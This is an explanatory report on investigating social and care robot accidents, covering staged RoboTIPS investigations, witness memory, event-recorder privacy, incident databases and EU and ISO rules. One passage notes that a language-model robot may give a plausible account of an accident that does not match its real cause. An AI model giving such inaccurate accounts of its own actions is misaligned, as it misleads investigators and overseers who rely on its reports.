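The draft came from RoboTIPS, a British project that also staged accidents to test the recorder and the investigation process. Its first scenario was Rose's fall. In a pilot in April 2022, five roboticists in Bristol played the resident, neighbour, paramedic, cleaner and manager while a Pepper robot moved around. Two colleagues from Oxford, who knew nothing about the scenario, then inspected the flat, read the log and interviewed everyone. According to Winfield, they correctly identified the robot's role, even though some of the testimony was unreliable.

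RoboTIPS (2025) reports the same result from the full exercise that July, with new volunteers and with investigators who specialised in accidents and robot safety. These successes are encouraging, but Pepper was running a behaviour the researchers had programmed in advance, and a real fault may leave much less clear evidence.

In June 2023 the project staged an investigation into a girl's addictive and stressful attachment to her robot dog. One of several causes was a software virus that changed the dog's behaviour. The researchers staged only the investigation because they didn't want to act out psychological harm to a child. The investigators used the log and interviews to identify why the dog had misbehaved, although a more careful attacker might also have altered the log. The exercise is useful because it combined a security breach with psychological rather than physical harm.

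The fullest account concerns a powered exoskeleton, a wearable robot that helps its user lift things, but its lessons about recorders also apply to social robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse scene that volunteers acted out in February 2024. Paul, who is wearing the exoskeleton, gets into a scuffle with his co-worker Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against advice, and drops a box on his face.

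The recorder was supposed to store 12 values every second, including signals from Paul's muscles, but the muscle data were missing because of a real fault on the day. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, though a shove can last less than a second and might fall between two entries. The investigators could therefore say only with low confidence that Paul might not have pushed Mike.

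The investigators were much more confident about the evidence from the data recorder. Every value in the log dropped to zero as Paul fell, which they took as evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had cut the power. The paper calls this evidence "clear and unambiguous", but it later acknowledges that a fault in the recorder could also produce a row of zeros. It recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot is powered up and working.

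The investigators also found the data hard to interpret without an exoskeleton expert on the team, and asked for a way to plot or replay them. They thought they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions, but worried that doing so could make them trust it too much. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, is a co-author of the 2020 framework, so the exercise can't show how well the method works for people who are new to it.

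### What witnesses miss, and what robots might make up

People who arrive after an accident can forget what the robot did. For *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021) interviewed 22 people online in November 2020. Each played a neighbour who finds a woman on the floor and hears her robot say that it can't connect to the internet. Drawings showed the scene. Minutes later, the interviewer asked them to describe what had happened, as if they were talking to a manager the next day. Several left out that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when asked directly about it.

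Real witnesses may remember an accident better than people shown a drawing of one, because a machine rolling towards one's feet is harder to forget. But they would be more upset, and would give their account hours or days later. Either way, the robot's speech and movements are worth logging, because witnesses can't be relied on to remember them.

Witnesses may also describe a robot as if it had moods. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues report in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that investigators interviewed for RoboTIPS expected people to call a robot shy or odd. They pointed out that a flight crew would be unlikely to call an autopilot aggressive. If a neighbour says that the robot "didn't want" to help Rose, the investigator has to find out what the neighbour saw. The robot may have turned away, stayed still or said something the neighbour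 misunderstood.

A robot with a language model could give its own account of an accident. Salvini and colleagues warn that this account may not match the process that led to the robot's action. For example, the model could produce a sensible reason why the robot drove to the kitchen when the real cause was a corrupted map. Salvini and colleagues also worry that judges may trust a machine's account too readily, whereas people know that human witnesses can lie or forget. An investigator should treat the robot's explanation as a lead and check it against the log.

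### Keeping a record without keeping everything

A recorder that took one image every ten seconds would store 8,640 pictures of Rose's home each day. Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020), in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, expected a home recorder to also need video, voice recordings and data on the user's position and condition. They did not settle how much of this an investigation requires. The recordings would include visitors, who may not know that the robot has a recorder.

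*Beyond Tasks* (2026) suggests several ways to limit what a home robot collects, such as gathering less data, processing it on the device and restricting who has access. The main findings in the investigation of Rose's fall came from the connection status, the sensor errors, the robot's position and its requests for help, none of which require a stored picture of her. A camera image could still have shown whether the sensors were dirty, so a robot might store pictures only when its readings stop making sense.

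The other obvious protection is to keep data only briefly, and Winfield and Winkle suggested keeping just the last few hours for their imaginary teddy bear. But Rose's investigators used records from the previous 24 hours to see that the connection had been dropping in and out. If the recorder had kept only three hours, they might have missed the pattern. It would also have overwritten the fall if nobody had found Rose until the next morning. One solution is a button that lets a neighbour or paramedic lock the existing record, since a robot that has missed a fall won't do so automatically.

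A robot's log is of little use to investigators if the maker won't release it. Salvini and colleagues recall that Apple refused to unlock a killer's iPhone after a mass shooting in California in 2015, and that in 2017 Amazon refused police access to data from a murder suspect's Echo speaker. Companies can have good reasons to protect their customers' privacy, but a robot's maker may be at fault for the accident. An investigator should therefore be able to read the log, with the owner's consent, without going through the maker.

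### Where reports end up

No single source currently brings together the accidents, near misses and security flaws of social robots. A designer who wants to learn from other companies' products has to combine several:

| Source | What it offers | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident monitor | A summary, the type of harm, who was affected, links to news articles | The technical cause, the versions affected, what to change |
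| Vulnerability disclosures | The flaw, the product, a severity score, sometimes a fix | Harm to people, and accidents without a security flaw |
| News investigations | What happened and how the maker responded | Dull failures and products that nobody looked into |
| Customer reviews | Everyday problems in ordinary homes | Causes, and breaches that owners can't see |
| Makers' own logs and support records | The most detail | Access for anyone outside the company |

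OECD's AI-written entry on Bondu illustrates the first row. OECD lists children as the people affected and human rights as the type of harm, and states that the contents don't represent its official views. A toy maker could learn from the entry that anyone with a Gmail account could get in, but not which check was missing or how to test for the same mistake. OECD's entry on Miko is even vaguer.

Such entries help people notice that talking toys keep exposing conversations, but they are a poor substitute for an investigation and exist only if somebody reports the event. Rose's accident would probably never appear, because an old woman's fall isn't newsworthy if she recovers. The vulnerability database launched in December 2026 would also omit the accident unless a security flaw caused the hub to fail.

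A more useful entry would give the robot's model and software version, the setting, the sequence of events, the cause and how certain it is, and what the maker changed. It could leave out the person's name and address. Entries should also cover near misses, since a robot that has lost its alarm connection is worth reporting even if nobody falls.

### Makers who don't want to know

Even a precise report is unlikely to get a flaw fixed if the maker won't read it. When researchers reported flaws in the Hypershell exoskeleton, the company replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions", as IOActive recounted in April 2026. The report had already been written, so reading it would have taken Hypershell very little effort. The refusal also forces researchers to either stay silent or publish a flaw that owners can't fix.

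Energize Lab's evasive first replies had a similar effect. Bondu, SharkNinja and Unitree all repaired flaws that researchers had reported to them, so IOActive's conclusion that the industry's relationship with security researchers has not materially improved since 2017 seems too sweeping. Responses now vary widely, and a buyer can't easily predict how a particular company will respond.

Before buying a robot, a care home could send a harmless test message to the maker's security contact and see whether a person answers. Hospitals and care homes buy enough robots to make a prompt reply a condition of sale, which a parent buying one toy can't do.

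### Reporting duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has made some of this compulsory. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that connect to a network or another device, and the maker's cloud services those products need to work. Under the adopted text, the reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on sale, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027.

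A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its robot must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The maker must also inform affected users.

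However, the duty to report a vulnerability applies only when a malicious actor has used it. It doesn't cover a flaw that a researcher finds and reports in good faith, as at Bondu, or an accident with no security element, such as the damage from disinfectant. The Act will therefore produce better information about attacks than about near misses.

The duties that take effect in December 2027 come closer to requiring makers to foresee harm. Makers will have to assess security risks for intended and reasonably foreseeable use, release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They will also need a contact address for vulnerability reports and a policy for handling them. A company that sells in the EU could then no longer simply turn researchers away, as Hypershell did.

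### Machinery law and safety standards

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027 under its corrected text. It covers many machines with powered moving parts but excludes a range of household appliances, so the maker of a home robot must first check whether the robot is covered. If it is, the maker must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which for a care robot would include someone cleaning it with disinfectant. Where the risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a danger, so safety engineers can no longer leave all attacks to the security team.

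The regulation requires a narrower version of an event recorder. Makers must enable a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale and keep it available for five years. For certain software-based safety systems, they must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. These records are meant to let authorities check that the machine complies, so a family has no automatic right to read them after an accident.

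ISO 13482, published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servants, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. According to Winfield and colleagues, it covers hazards such as battery charging, robot motion, wrong autonomous decisions and people failing to notice the robot. It excludes toys and medical robots, and it doesn't address ethical hazards, so a maker could follow it closely without ever considering deception or dependency. ISO has been preparing a new edition that covers service robots generally, so a maker should check which edition a certificate refers to.

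Cutting the power usually makes a wheeled robot safe, but a two-legged robot may then fall on the person it was about to hit. A standard for wheeled robots can easily miss this hazard. In 2025, ISO was developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Because it is meant for factories and warehouses, it won't settle what a humanoid should do when it loses power beside a child. Until a suitable standard exists, the maker has to decide what the robot should do and justify that decision.

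### Liability for software and for what others already knew

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies, through each member state's national law, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product. A court deciding whether a robot is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after sale, and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. A maker can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update, or by a missing security update, while the product remains under the maker's control.

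If a robot hijacked by a criminal injures someone because its maker left out a login check, the criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability to that person. Compensation under the directive can cover medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data, but a breach of privacy alone doesn't give grounds for a claim. A parent whose child's conversations leaked would therefore have to rely mainly on data protection law.

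The directive also gives makers a reason to include event recorders. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply. A maker whose robot keeps a clear log can more easily show that the robot worked properly.

A maker can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Member states can limit this defence. The test is what was known in the field, even if the design team was unaware of it. Once an investigator has published a finding that disinfectant ruins a fall detector, later makers will find it hard to use this defence for the same defect.
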